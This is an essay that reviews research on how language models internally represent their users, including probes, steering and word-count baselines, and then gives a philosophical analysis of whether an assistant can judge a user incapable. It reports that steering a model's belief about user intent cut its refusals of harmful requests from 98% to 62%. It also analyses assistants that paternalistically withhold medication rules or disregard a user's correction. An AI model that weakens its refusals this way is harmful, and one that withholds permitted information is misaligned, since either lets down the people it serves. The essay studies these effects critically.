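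For the steering test, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute and had the model answer each one twice, steered in opposite directions. GPT-4 had to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
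| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes steered better. Chen and colleagues suggest the control probes steered better because they learned from activity recorded as the model prepared for many tasks, not just describing the user.

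In one example, the model explained the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to proteins. When steered towards "college and more", it gave a textbook answer. When steered towards "some schooling", it added emoji and compared RNA to a delivery boy carrying messages from a big kid to a little kid. An adult who had left school early would probably find that insulting, but many of the invented users were probably children, because the instructions for creating them defined "some schooling" as elementary school, middle school or pre-high school. The direction may therefore combine having little schooling with being young, and answering a child this way isn't condescending.

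Steering the model on socioeconomic status changed its factual claims as well as its tone. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the unsteered model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When steered towards low status, it said there were no direct flights, which is false. A poorer user might well prefer a cheaper connection, but a user who believed this answer wouldn't know there was a choice.

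Asking the model about its picture of the user didn't work well. When the user asked it to state their gender, it declined in 88% of conversations, saying it couldn't make assumptions. In one case that Chen and colleagues examined layer by layer, the middle layers already favoured the right answer and the last two overrode it. So when an assistant says it hasn't formed an impression of someone, that is weak evidence that it hasn't.

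They also built a dashboard that showed the four estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people, nearly all students or researchers, tried it. After six turns, the estimates for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Five people felt uncomfortable seeing the estimates. Six said the user model partly resembled how people deal with each other, and one of them found this reassuring. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile".

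One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model represented him as female. The probe's reading was wrong about his gender, but it seems to have matched how the model was treating him. For deciding whether an assistant has misjudged someone, that match matters more than whether the reading is true of the person.

### Stereotypes over several rounds

The invented users had to reflect their attributes, so they often relied on stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that this makes it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. They instead wrote 14,000 conversations from templates. Each began with an introduction that either stated the user's age, gender, race or class or gave no such information. Six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed. They trained their probes only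 on the introductions and included a "no information" category.

When users said nothing about themselves and talked about neutral things such as bread and water, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B mostly predicted "no information". Stereotyped topics shifted the probes' predictions. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified 7.4% of users as Asian after neutral conversations and 98.8% after conversations about things like miso soup. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked directly what their race or gender was, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers.

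Even when a user introduced himself as a man, the models sometimes stopped representing him as one after he talked about clothing design. In such cases, probes on Llama put users in the wrong gender group up to 38.6% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues could usually correct this by steering the model towards the stated identity. Steering towards "no information" worked less well and sometimes made answers even more likely to mention the stereotyped group.

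They also noticed that, for Llama and Gemma, the age probe drifted towards "child" during neutral conversations. If the models did treat users of unstated age as children, that would help explain some complaints about being infantilized. But the probes were trained only on introductions, so the drift may only mean that the probes become unreliable later in a conversation.

### Tracing an inference to neurons

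A probe finds a direction spread across thousands of numbers but doesn't show how the model computed it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced outputs of Llama 3.1 8B back to individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, by estimating how much each contributed to the next word.

To test user modelling, the researchers had the user mention something about themselves, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and ask for a made-up Wikipedia infobox about their life. The researchers started the reply so that the model had to fill in a gender. One neuron contributed more in every male case than in any other. Another, whose automatically generated description mentions LGBTQ+ identities, separated the non-binary cases from the rest almost perfectly.

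Arora and colleagues call the task "relatively contrived", and its results could have a less interesting explanation. A neuron that helps the model write the word "Male" would be more active in the male cases even if the model had formed no picture of the user before it had to fill in the box. Arora and colleagues also report that the model doesn't keep inferences about the user at a fixed token. Probes usually read from one place, so they could miss an inference held somewhere else.

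### Beliefs passed through a narrow channel

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, start from the model's own beliefs about the user, right or wrong. They use two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation. The second sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, for instance whether their intent is good-faith or abusive. A small trained component then passes 128 numbers from one copy to the other:

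$$v = A\,h_1, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + B\,v$$

Here $h_1$ is the first copy's activity at the end of the conversation, $h_2$ is the second copy's activity, and $A$ and $B$ are grids of weights. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy's answers match the answers the model gives when given the conversation. The second copy is never given the conversation, so all its information about this particular user comes through those 128 numbers.

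They trained the component on about 50,000 conversations from real chats and adversarial prompts, and covered 13 attributes. They tested it by trying to flip the model's multiple-choice answers about the user, for example from male to female. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering through the 128 numbers flipped 78% of answers, compared with 21% for steering the full activity and 13% for random directions of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other two models, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The steering also wasn't very precise. In Llama, changing one attribute flipped the answers about the others 37% of the time on average.

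Holmov and colleagues trained separate probes on explicit statements such as "I don't have much money". Llama's probes scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on what the model had inferred from natural conversations. Guessing would score about 0.34. So in the biography experiments, a model may represent Alexei, who says in his first message that he left school early, quite differently from a real user whose schooling it has to infer.

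They also steered Llama while it responded to harmful requests, without changing the wording of the requests. It refused 98% of them without steering and 62% when steered towards believing the user's intent was benign. Steering in random directions lowered refusals to 87%, as did an unrelated change of gender. So about 11 points of the 36-point drop could have come from steering of any kind, and the other 25 seem to depend on what the model believed about the user.

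That is the clearest evidence in these studies that a picture of the user can affect a refusal. But the picture is of a suspicious user, and most refusals of harmful requests protect other people rather than the user. Holmov and colleagues found that the directions for adversarial, hostile and sceptical users were nearly the same, so "intent" may be too specific a name for what they changed.

### What the wording alone gives away

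These studies mostly treat an accurate probe as a sign that the model has inferred something about the user. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe's accuracy means little until we know how accurately a reader could guess the same thing from the text alone, without the model.

To find out, Garg trained a classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. It counted words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, without access to a language model. It scored 0.98 for age, the same as the reading probe, and 0.97 for education, where the reading probe scored 0.96. All four reading probes were within the margin of error of the classifier's score, and all four control probes scored lower than the classifier.

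Garg calls the score from the text alone the *floor*. The *ceiling* is the best score that anyone could get from everything the model received. The normalized score is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A score of 0 means the probe did no better than the text classifier, and a score of 1 means it did as well as possible. Nobody knows the true ceiling on performance for these conversations, so Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive score.

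For gender, the rounded figures give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. The published score is 0.27, because Garg used an unrounded floor. For education, the rounded figures give (0.96 − 0.97) / (1 − 0.97) = −0.33, while the published score is −0.24. Working backwards, the unrounded floor must have been about 0.9677:

$$U = \frac{0.96 - 0.9677}{1 - 0.9677} \approx -0.24$$

| Attribute | Floor (wording alone) | Reading probe | Control probe | Normalized, reading | Normalized, control |
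|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

The normalized scores make small differences look large. In a test set of 900 conversations, the size Chen and colleagues used for education, the gap between 0.96 and 0.9677 is about seven conversations. When the floor is this close to the ceiling, a few conversations can change the normalized score a lot. Garg therefore relies on comparing the accuracies directly for these probes.

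Some probes pass this check. Garg also examined probes that other researchers had trained on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones. The researchers had tested these probes on translations between Spanish and English, where the wording of the number comparisons is no help. The text classifier scored 0.49, about chance, while the probes scored 0.97. The normalized score is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94, so nearly all of what the probes could read had to come from the model.

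The word counter did so well on user attributes because the invented users kept revealing those attributes in their messages. It scored about as high when given only the user's side of the conversation. It also partly learned the style of the chatbot that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. That test left out education because the released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for it.

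Garg says the objection shows only that the accuracies don't establish a user model, and that one may still exist. If Llama-2-Chat does form a picture of its users, it has to form it from their words, so a probe would score highly on these conversations whether or not the model forms one.

Some of the other evidence is stronger. Chen and colleagues tested their gender probe, without retraining it, on comments by 3,044 Reddit users, and it scored 0.85, where guessing would score 0.50. Garg's word counter dropped to 0.76 on gender when applied to a different chatbot's writing, and it would probably do at least as badly on Reddit comments. That suggests the probe detected something the word counter would not. But nobody reports running the word counter on the same comments, and this test covered only gender.

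The stereotype experiment also seems fairly safe. A word counter trained only on introductions would have no basis for connecting miso soup with being Asian, so the connection presumably came from the model. But the researchers read the activity after inserting "I think the race of this user is", which may have prompted the inference. Similarly, a person who had never wondered about a stranger's age could still guess it when asked. Holmov and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their 128 numbers come from the end of the conversation, before any question about the user. However, they compare their probes with random vectors and not with a text classifier, so we don't know how accurate a classifier would be using the text alone.

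### Whether steering escapes the objection

Steering doesn't depend on a probe's accuracy. A word counter can predict that a user left school early, but it doesn't provide a direction that someone could add to the model's activity to change the reply. So Garg's objection doesn't undermine the steering results. Garg doesn't claim that it does, since the floor-and-ceiling method doesn't test whether a model uses the information.

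It is hard, though, to work out what the direction stands for. Suppose the education direction means "write simply". Adding it would produce the delivery boy and the emoji, and GPT-4 would correctly match that answer to the less educated user, even if the model had no representation of a user. The control probes are especially open to this reading because they come from just before the model answers, when its activity probably carries information about the coming reply.

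A preference for simple writing wouldn't remove direct flights to Hawaii from the replies, but a direction for low prices might. A poor user and a request for budget travel would lead to similar replies, so it is hard to tell from steering alone which of the two the direction represents.

The strength of the intervention also matters. Chen and colleagues added their direction at ten layers and kept adding it until the reply was complete. When Neplenbroek and colleagues increased the strength, answers mentioned the user's group more and more, until they contained nothing else. Interventions this strong can show that a direction is able to change a model's replies, but not that the much smaller differences between real users do so.

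The refusal experiment addresses more of these worries because it included random directions and an unrelated attribute. Together, the steering results make it likely that some models hold information related to the user and that this information can affect their answers. The results don't show how much of it is about the person rather than about the kind of reply that would suit the conversation.

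### Education is not competence

Even a perfect probe for education wouldn't show that a model represents the user as incapable. Someone who left school at 14 may manage their money and health better than a professor does. Socioeconomic status is an even weaker sign of competence, since it mostly concerns what someone can afford. A model could represent both accurately without inferring anything about what the user can understand or decide.

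None of the probes in these studies measures competence itself. Of the 13 user attributes that Holmov and colleagues chose, the closest is reasoning complexity, which they divide into simple, moderate and sophisticated. Steering flipped the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about this attribute every time in Llama, 55% of the time in Qwen and 60% in OLMo. So researchers can change how these models rate a user's reasoning, but Holmov and colleagues didn't test whether a user rated as a simple reasoner gets more warnings or fewer facts.

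Their list also includes the user's emotional state, with options such as neutral, stressed and sad. This attribute is closer to what went wrong in the San Francisco reply. In all three models, the average user came out as emotionally neutral, though with low confidence. A researcher could check whether a question about dating moves that estimate towards "sad", and whether the estimate affects how much the model consoles the user.

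### What a sound claim would need

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model withholds the answer to the fasting question because it represents the user as someone who can't handle it. The researcher would first train a word-count classifier as a text baseline, using the same conversations as the probe, then test both on the same held-out conversations and report both scores. If the probe doesn't clearly outperform the baseline, the researcher can't conclude anything about the model from the probe's accuracy.

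The probe can only outperform a word counter if word counts alone don't reveal the answer. The data must contain some cues, because all the model's information about a user comes from text, but they can leave out cues that a word counter could have learned. One way is to train on one kind of evidence and test on another, such as training on users who describe how they reason and testing on users who reason well or badly about a recipe or a train timetable. Another is to write two users' messages in nearly the same vocabulary but have only one user reach a sensible conclusion.

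The last step is to test whether the model's estimate of the user's competence causes the paternalism. The researcher would keep the fasting question and the earlier conversation identical, steer the estimate up or down, and count the refusals, warnings and soothing remarks. Steering in random directions with the same strength would show how much any disturbance changes the replies. Steering an unrelated attribute, such as the user's continent, would show whether competence in particular matters, and steering along a direction for plain writing would help rule out a mere change of style. The steering should stay within the range of differences found between real conversations.

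Outsiders can run all of this on open models such as Llama, but not on Claude 3 Opus, which produced the most striking refusals in the biography experiments, because only Anthropic can read and alter its internal activity.

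## When a representation of the user is a judgment of competence

Evidence that a model represents a user as having left school early is not enough to show that it judges her unable to decide something. That judgment has further requirements, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can meet them.

### A leaflet and a missed tablet

Joan has started taking a tablet for her blood pressure. She photographs the leaflet, sends it to an assistant and types, "what do i do if i forget one, writing is tiny". The model infers from the way she types that she left school early. According to the leaflet, patients who miss a tablet should take it when they remember, unless the next one is nearly due, and should never take two at once.

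The assistant could simplify this by writing, "Take it when you remember. If it's nearly time for the next one, skip it. Never take two." Or it could write, "Don't worry about the rules. If you forget one, ring your pharmacist." The first reply contains the whole rule, and most people would prefer it to the leaflet whatever their schooling. The second takes away a decision that the leaflet left to Joan. The same inference about her schooling could produce either reply, so it can't itself be the judgment that she is unable to decide.

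A reasonable proposal is that the assistant judges Joan unable to decide if it meets five conditions:

1. It is in a state with the content that Joan can't understand or decide something.
2. That state rates her against a standard, as well as predicting what she will do.
3. The state helps to determine the reply.
4. Good evidence against the state could change it.
5. The state belongs to the assistant as a whole and not just to one component.

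None of these requires that the assistant feel anything, or that it be wrong about Joan.

### From schooling to ability

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) explains why identifying a system's active concepts isn't enough to establish what it represents. For example, the concepts of killing and of people would both be active in a system that represents an order to kill people, but also in one that represents an order to spare them. Even knowing the complete proposition doesn't establish the system's attitude to it, because the system could believe it, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. In Joan's case, the concepts *patient* and *unable* could be active because the model takes her to be unable, because it is working out what would happen if she were, or because the leaflet has a paragraph for carers.

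Some internal features may not stand for a concept. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic, and points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model talks down to people might reflect a habit of style without representing any view of anyone's ability.

People may look down on each other without thinking anything so explicit. A waiter who hands the wine list to the husband may never have thought that wives can't choose wine, but his behaviour elsewhere would probably fit that thought. He would be surprised if the wife sent a bottle back, and he might ask her husband whether it was really corked. A model could show a similar pattern. We have more reason to think the assistant holds a view of Joan's ability if it sends her to her pharmacist, leaves out the side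 effects and suggests that a relative read the leaflet with her than if it does only one of these things.

The second condition distinguishes a low rating of someone's competence from a prediction that they will make a mistake. A pharmacist may expect one patient in six to get the missed-tablet rule wrong, and think the tiny print is to blame. She thinks less of a patient only if she attributes the expected mistake to the patient falling short of what an adult ought to manage. Quong's version of the motive-based account has a similar limit, since he doesn't count blameless ignorance as a lack of ability.

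Detecting an evaluation in a machine would be difficult, but researchers could try by holding fixed its forecast of how likely the user is to make a mistake. Suppose a model gives the same probability for Joan, a surgeon who has just finished a night shift, and someone with a smudged leaflet. The forecast explains the reply if the model takes the decision away from all three. But if it takes the decision away only from Joan, something besides expected error is affecting the reply, possibly a low rating of her competence.

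Without this condition, every estimate of risk would be a judgment of the person, including an insurer's estimate that a careful driver may crash in fog. It is still probably the easiest of the five conditions to dispute, since someone might say that "you'll get this wrong" is unflattering enough to count as a judgment, whatever the speaker thinks would cause the mistake.

### What the state does in the conversation

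An internal state that never affects the reply can't have caused the assistant to intervene. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the point with Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could decode the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity to change the contents of a square, the model's moves fit the edited board.

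In Joan's case, the state meets the third condition only if it helps decide whether the assistant tells her the rule or sends her to the pharmacist. It doesn't meet the condition if it only makes the assistant's sentences shorter.

This kind of use is easy to see in some systems because the inferences are in plain English. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Dawn that watched 12 people use their computers for at least four days, wrote down inferences about their motives, and proposed things it could do for them. In the main example, it infers that a student loves learning but has too many other commitments, so it protects time for learning in her calendar. The participants' ratings suggested that acting on such inferences met their underlying needs better. In a separate comparison with an earlier method, people rated the inferences as much deeper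 (1.17 against −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72).

Wanting to learn and being overcommitted aren't failings. But a system designed this way could just as easily record that the student can't manage her time, and then manage it for her. That would satisfy the first and third conditions, so both seem achievable for current AI.

The fourth condition is that a belief must be able to respond to evidence. It comes from an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise. Helton argues that you believe something only if you ought to give it up when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that you ought to do something only if you can. This seems to count against language models having beliefs, because their weights stop changing after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn within a conversation,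 from examples and corrections. The temporary states in a model's activity can therefore qualify as beliefs, even if the contents of its weights can't.

A general association between careless typing and incapacity would be in the model's weights, which nothing Joan writes can change. An estimate of Joan herself would be in the model's activity, and it might change as soon as she mentioned that she used to be a nurse. By Helton's argument, only the estimate could be a belief, because only the estimate can change in response to what she writes.

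A reading of Joan must be open to evidence to count as a judgment of her competence. If it would stay the same whatever she wrote, it is more like a stuck fuel gauge. The most insulting opinions are often the ones people refuse to give up, but these can still meet the requirement, because a bigot who refuses to reconsider is still able to.

Finally, the judgment has to belong to the assistant. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a hierarchy of systems that starts with the bare model, which only predicts the next token. Shanahan finds it misleading to say that something so passive has beliefs, but thinks the word becomes more appropriate as the model becomes part of a larger system that acts. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that questions about representation mainly concern the model and questions about action mainly concern the chatbot.

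Suppose the assistant would have told Joan the rule, but a separate filter labels her "vulnerable" and replaces the answer with advice to ring the pharmacist. The label is about Joan and determines what she reads, but it isn't the assistant's opinion, just as a receptionist's opinion of a patient they turn away isn't the doctor's. If the assistant itself held this opinion, it should also affect how the assistant answers Joan's next question, or what it tells a daughter who asks whether Joan can manage her tablets alone.

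This condition excludes some unconscious biases. A doctor with such a bias may treat patients unfairly, but if she sincerely thinks they are capable and would say so to anyone, "she thinks you're incapable" seems a poor description of what went wrong.

### Whether a language model can believe anything

The conditions assume that a language model can be in a state that amounts to belief. On interpretationist theories, a system believes whatever best explains its behaviour, and its internal workings aren't directly relevant. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

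Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a theory of this kind in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. In a comment on a Substack essay by pauldfr, Goldstein says that beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology.

If Goldstein and Lederman are right, the experiments with user biographies are direct evidence about what assistants believe, even without probes. Suppose an assistant sends Joan and people like her to the pharmacist, tells everyone else the rule, and otherwise acts as if it wants to keep people safe. The best explanation may well be that it believes Joan can't apply the rule. If it sends everybody to the pharmacist, we can explain what it does without assuming it has any belief about Joan.

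Goldstein and Levinstein find some support for this approach in coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. But they also note that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt and that current agents typically start each session from scratch.

They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can change a model's behaviour a lot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) gives the example of asking a model to play a villain, which instantly reverses what it seems to believe. The paper concludes that such states are better described as predictions that depend heavily on context.

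Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday needn't share the interests of the one that wrote poetry with you on Monday. Alternatively, the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe.

Treating each conversation as its own agent works fairly well for Joan. She hasn't asked the assistant to play a villain, so its beliefs in that role hardly matter. The test is whether its reply stays the same when details unrelated to her ability change. If it gives her the rule when she writes "miss a dose" but refers her to a pharmacist when she writes "forget one", it is reacting to her vocabulary, and a belief about her competence would explain little. The idea that the assistant has a stable wish to please is less reassuring,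 because an assistant with that goal might tell Joan she is capable while believing she isn't.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside the question of real belief by calling the things we talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Congdon reports that Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat it cleans, has quasi-beliefs about the flat's layout.

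The term "quasi-belief" is useful in experiments because researchers can ask whether an assistant quasi-believes that Joan is incapable without first agreeing on a theory of belief. But a quasi-belief about Joan isn't enough to insult her, since a vacuum cleaner could quasi-believe that she is in the way without insulting her. Congdon objects that someone eventually has to determine whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief, and a motive-based account of insult does seem to need an answer. Goldstein answers that states which play this explanatory role are real mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that our everyday habit of attributing mental states gives us a reason to attribute undemanding ones, such as beliefs and desires, to language models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. It urges more caution about consciousness.

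Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representational theories, on which a system believes that Joan can't apply the rule only if one of its internal states represents this and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether those representations guide behaviour stably enough to be beliefs.

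An experiment that Chalmers discusses shows how a representation can fall short of a belief. Researchers found a layer in the language model GPT-J that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location, and edited it so that the model put the tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally give both answers.

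A state that makes the assistant send Joan to the pharmacist could be just as narrow. If strengthening it changed the assistant's answer about missed tablets but not its answers about side effects or alcohol, the state would look more like a rule about missed tablets than a view of Joan.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a more general doubt about a common method, which is to find an internal state, check that it does what common sense expects of a belief, and conclude that it is one. The paper argues that this method has problems even in the standard examples and that researchers also need evidence from behaviour. Chalmers could accept much of this, since he also thinks that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it.

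Other philosophers think that judgment requires understanding or commitment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts *reckoning* with *judgment*. Reckoning is calculating with symbols, which AI systems do extremely well. Judgment requires caring whether the world is as the symbols represent it, having a sense that something is at stake, and taking responsibility for getting it right. Smith thinks that current kinds of AI only reckon. On this view, the assistant has calculated something from Joan's text but hasn't formed an opinion of her.

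Plenty of people fall short of Smith's standard too. A shop assistant who glances at Joan's coat and decides that she can't afford the good shoes hasn't deliberated carefully or shown any ethical commitment, but Joan would be right to say that he had judged her. Smith could reply that the shop assistant is at least capable of caring whether he is right, so we can demand better of him. That difference is real, but it seems to bear more on whether we can hold him to account than on whether he has a low opinion of Joan.

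Smith's view casts the most doubt on whether an assistant can meet the second condition. Forecasting a mistake, using the forecast and revising it in light of new evidence all look like reckoning. It is less clear how a system could measure Joan against what an adult ought to manage if nothing matters to it. Someone who agrees with Smith could say that the assistant expects Joan to fail and acts on that expectation, but doesn't look down on her. Chalmers suspects that disputes over which states are really beliefs are partly verbal, and that seems true of a dispute over whether the forecast is a belief. Whether the assistant looks down on Joan seems a more substantial question.

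### Whether a belief can wrong the person it is about

Suppose the assistant does believe that Joan can't apply the rule. On Enoch's view, nobody wrongs her merely by believing what the evidence supports. Some philosophers disagree and think a belief can wrong the person it is about, apart from anything the believer does. They call this *doxastic wronging*.

In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception she resists the wine, but someone spills a glass on her sleeve. When she gets home, proud of herself, her spouse smells the wine and concludes that she has been drinking. The spouse has good evidence and might say nothing, but many people feel the spouse owes her an apology.

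Basu and Schroeder argue that moral considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs, much as we check a parachute more carefully than a suitcase. They are responding to the objection that evidence should settle what we believe, and that the fact that a belief would hurt someone isn't evidence against it. Their response is close to Hojlund's argument about equality.

In *When Beliefs Wrong* (2018), Schroeder argues that a belief wrongs someone only if it diminishes them and is false. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Basu argues that even a true and well-supported belief can wrong someone, such as the belief that a particular diner will tip badly because of his race. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (2018), Berislav Marušić and Stephen White locate the problem in how the believer reasons. They draw on Strawson's two stances and object to treating a person as something to predict.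 If Joan says she'll remember to skip a late tablet, a friend would normally take her word. Someone who instead looks up how often people like her forget could wrong her in Marušić and White's sense, even if the figures are good.

The assistant's inference about Joan is a prediction of this kind, and it may also be a weak one. Suppose that 30% of users left school early, that 20% of them would misapply the missed-tablet rule, and that 10% of other users would. These figures are invented. The error rate for all users is then

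$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.13$$

If Joan's typing raises the probability that she left school early to 70%, her estimated risk becomes

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.17$$

So the inference raises the estimated risk that Joan will misapply the rule from 13% to 17%. Out of 100 users who type like her, 83 would apply the rule correctly. An assistant that sent all 100 to the pharmacist would take the decision away from those 83 to protect the other 17.

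A model that stopped at 17% would think Joan probably can decide. To conclude that she can't, it would have to treat a modest difference between groups as a fact about her, and Basu and Schroeder's demand for more evidence applies to that step. The model might instead send her to the pharmacist because a double dose could be dangerous enough to justify caution even at 17%. That would be caution rather than a low opinion of her, but the model should then be nearly as cautious with everyone else, at 13%.

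It is doubtful whether the rest of the argument carries over to an assistant. Marušić and White's argument depends on what people owe each other in their relationships, such as the trust a spouse owes us. People don't expect a spam filter to trust them. A warm persona may encourage Joan to expect trust from the assistant, but that doesn't show that the assistant owes it to her. Her complaint is stronger if it is about how the assistant treated her, with the belief as part of the explanation.

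That complaint might hold even if the assistant was right about her. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and others with special responsibilities towards people deny someone recognition respect if they leave a high-stakes decision about that person to an AI system. In Susienka's view, this is true even if human experts would have decided the same way, because the person deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them.

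A missed blood-pressure tablet is usually less serious than a prison sentence, and the assistant on Joan's phone isn't her doctor, so the argument is less relevant to her case. It would be more relevant if her pharmacy had replaced its telephone line with the assistant, but it would then be a criticism of the pharmacy. The reply that sends Joan to her pharmacist does quite well by Susienka's standard, since it refers her to a human with duties towards her.

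### Three versions of the case

Suppose the assistant sends Joan to the pharmacist because it believes she can't apply the rule, and that it meets all five conditions.

In one version, the model is right about Joan's schooling, which ended when she was 15. But she has run the payroll of a haulage firm for thirty years and would have no trouble with the rule, so the model is wrong about her ability. Schroeder could say that the belief about her ability wrongs her, even though a probe for education would score the inference about her schooling as correct.

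The model would be right about both only if Joan really did muddle such rules. Schroeder would then find no wrong in the belief, but Basu might still find one if the model had inferred it only from a group Joan belongs to. Either way the assistant has judged her, since a judgment can be true. But if Joan had mentioned taking two tablets by mistake last week, the model would have had evidence about her in particular, and the advice to ring the pharmacist would be hard to fault.

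In another version, Joan is a retired pharmacist typing with one thumb on a cracked screen, so the inference is mistaken. She could now complain both that the assistant thought she couldn't manage and that it had very little reason to think so, though she might just laugh. If it had sent her the rule in plain words, the same mistake about her schooling would have done her no harm, and she would probably never have noticed it.

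Now suppose she corrects the assistant, writing that she was a pharmacist for thirty years and would like the rule. The assistant congratulates her on her experience and repeats that it is safest to call her pharmacist. Many people would find this version the most contemptuous, but its evidence for a judgment is also the hardest to interpret. Until now the case has assumed that the assistant meets all five conditions. Without that assumption, at least four explanations fit the reply.

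| Explanation | Effect of the correction on the model's estimate of her ability | Reply to a user who gives no clues about schooling | Does the assistant judge Joan unable to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is stuck | None, and no other evidence would change it | The rule | No, because the state can't respond to evidence |
| The company has a rule for all users | It rises | Ring the pharmacist | No, because the estimate doesn't affect the reply |
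| The model doubts that she was a pharmacist | It rises a little, and would rise more with proof | The rule | Yes, and it also doubts her honesty |
| The model believes her but thinks she can no longer cope | It stays low, but other evidence could raise it | The rule | Yes |

A researcher with access to the model could test these explanations by measuring the estimate before and after the correction, trying stronger evidence, and sending the same question from a user who gives no clues. Joan can try only a rough version of this, by turning off the assistant's memory, starting a new conversation and asking again in careful English. If it still tells her to ring the pharmacist, the most likely explanation is a policy that applies to everyone. If it tells her the rule, her typing probably made the difference, but she still won't know whether the assistant had an opinion of her.

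## Whether the system itself can be disrespectful

Even if Joan found out that the assistant had judged her unable to apply the missed-tablet rule, she wouldn't know whether it had been disrespectful. Disrespect is a failure of regard, and a low opinion of someone's ability is only one of the things that can lead to it. Her pharmacist could judge a confused patient unable to apply the rule and still treat that patient with complete respect, by telling her so and asking what help she would like. A clerk who thinks Joan could easily apply the rule could still be disrespectful, by keeping it to himself because he doesn't want to take the time to explain it.

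### What regard requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect begins with everyday examples, from traffic laws to other people's feelings and rights. A driver who stops at a red light only because of the camera has respected the traffic laws well enough. But a man who listens to his wife only when her brother is in the room doesn't respect her, because he doesn't take her views seriously.

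*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* defines recognition respect more broadly than Fox does, as changing one's behaviour in consideration of some fact about a situation. Lift doors that reopen when someone is standing between them would meet that definition, so regard for a person must require more than behaviour that fits the facts.

A more demanding standard comes from Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, who were answering the worry that companies can't care about anyone. They think a full moral agent must be able to care in the sense that it can:

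1. recognise what matters morally in a situation, including the people in it
2. respond to this non-strategically, and not just to avoid trouble or gain something
3. examine itself and adjust its priorities when it recognises that it has responded badly.

Regard for Joan would then mean that the system notices the decision about her tablet is hers, gives that some weight even if she would never complain, and changes course if it discovers that it has ignored her. Such a system could still overrule her in an emergency.

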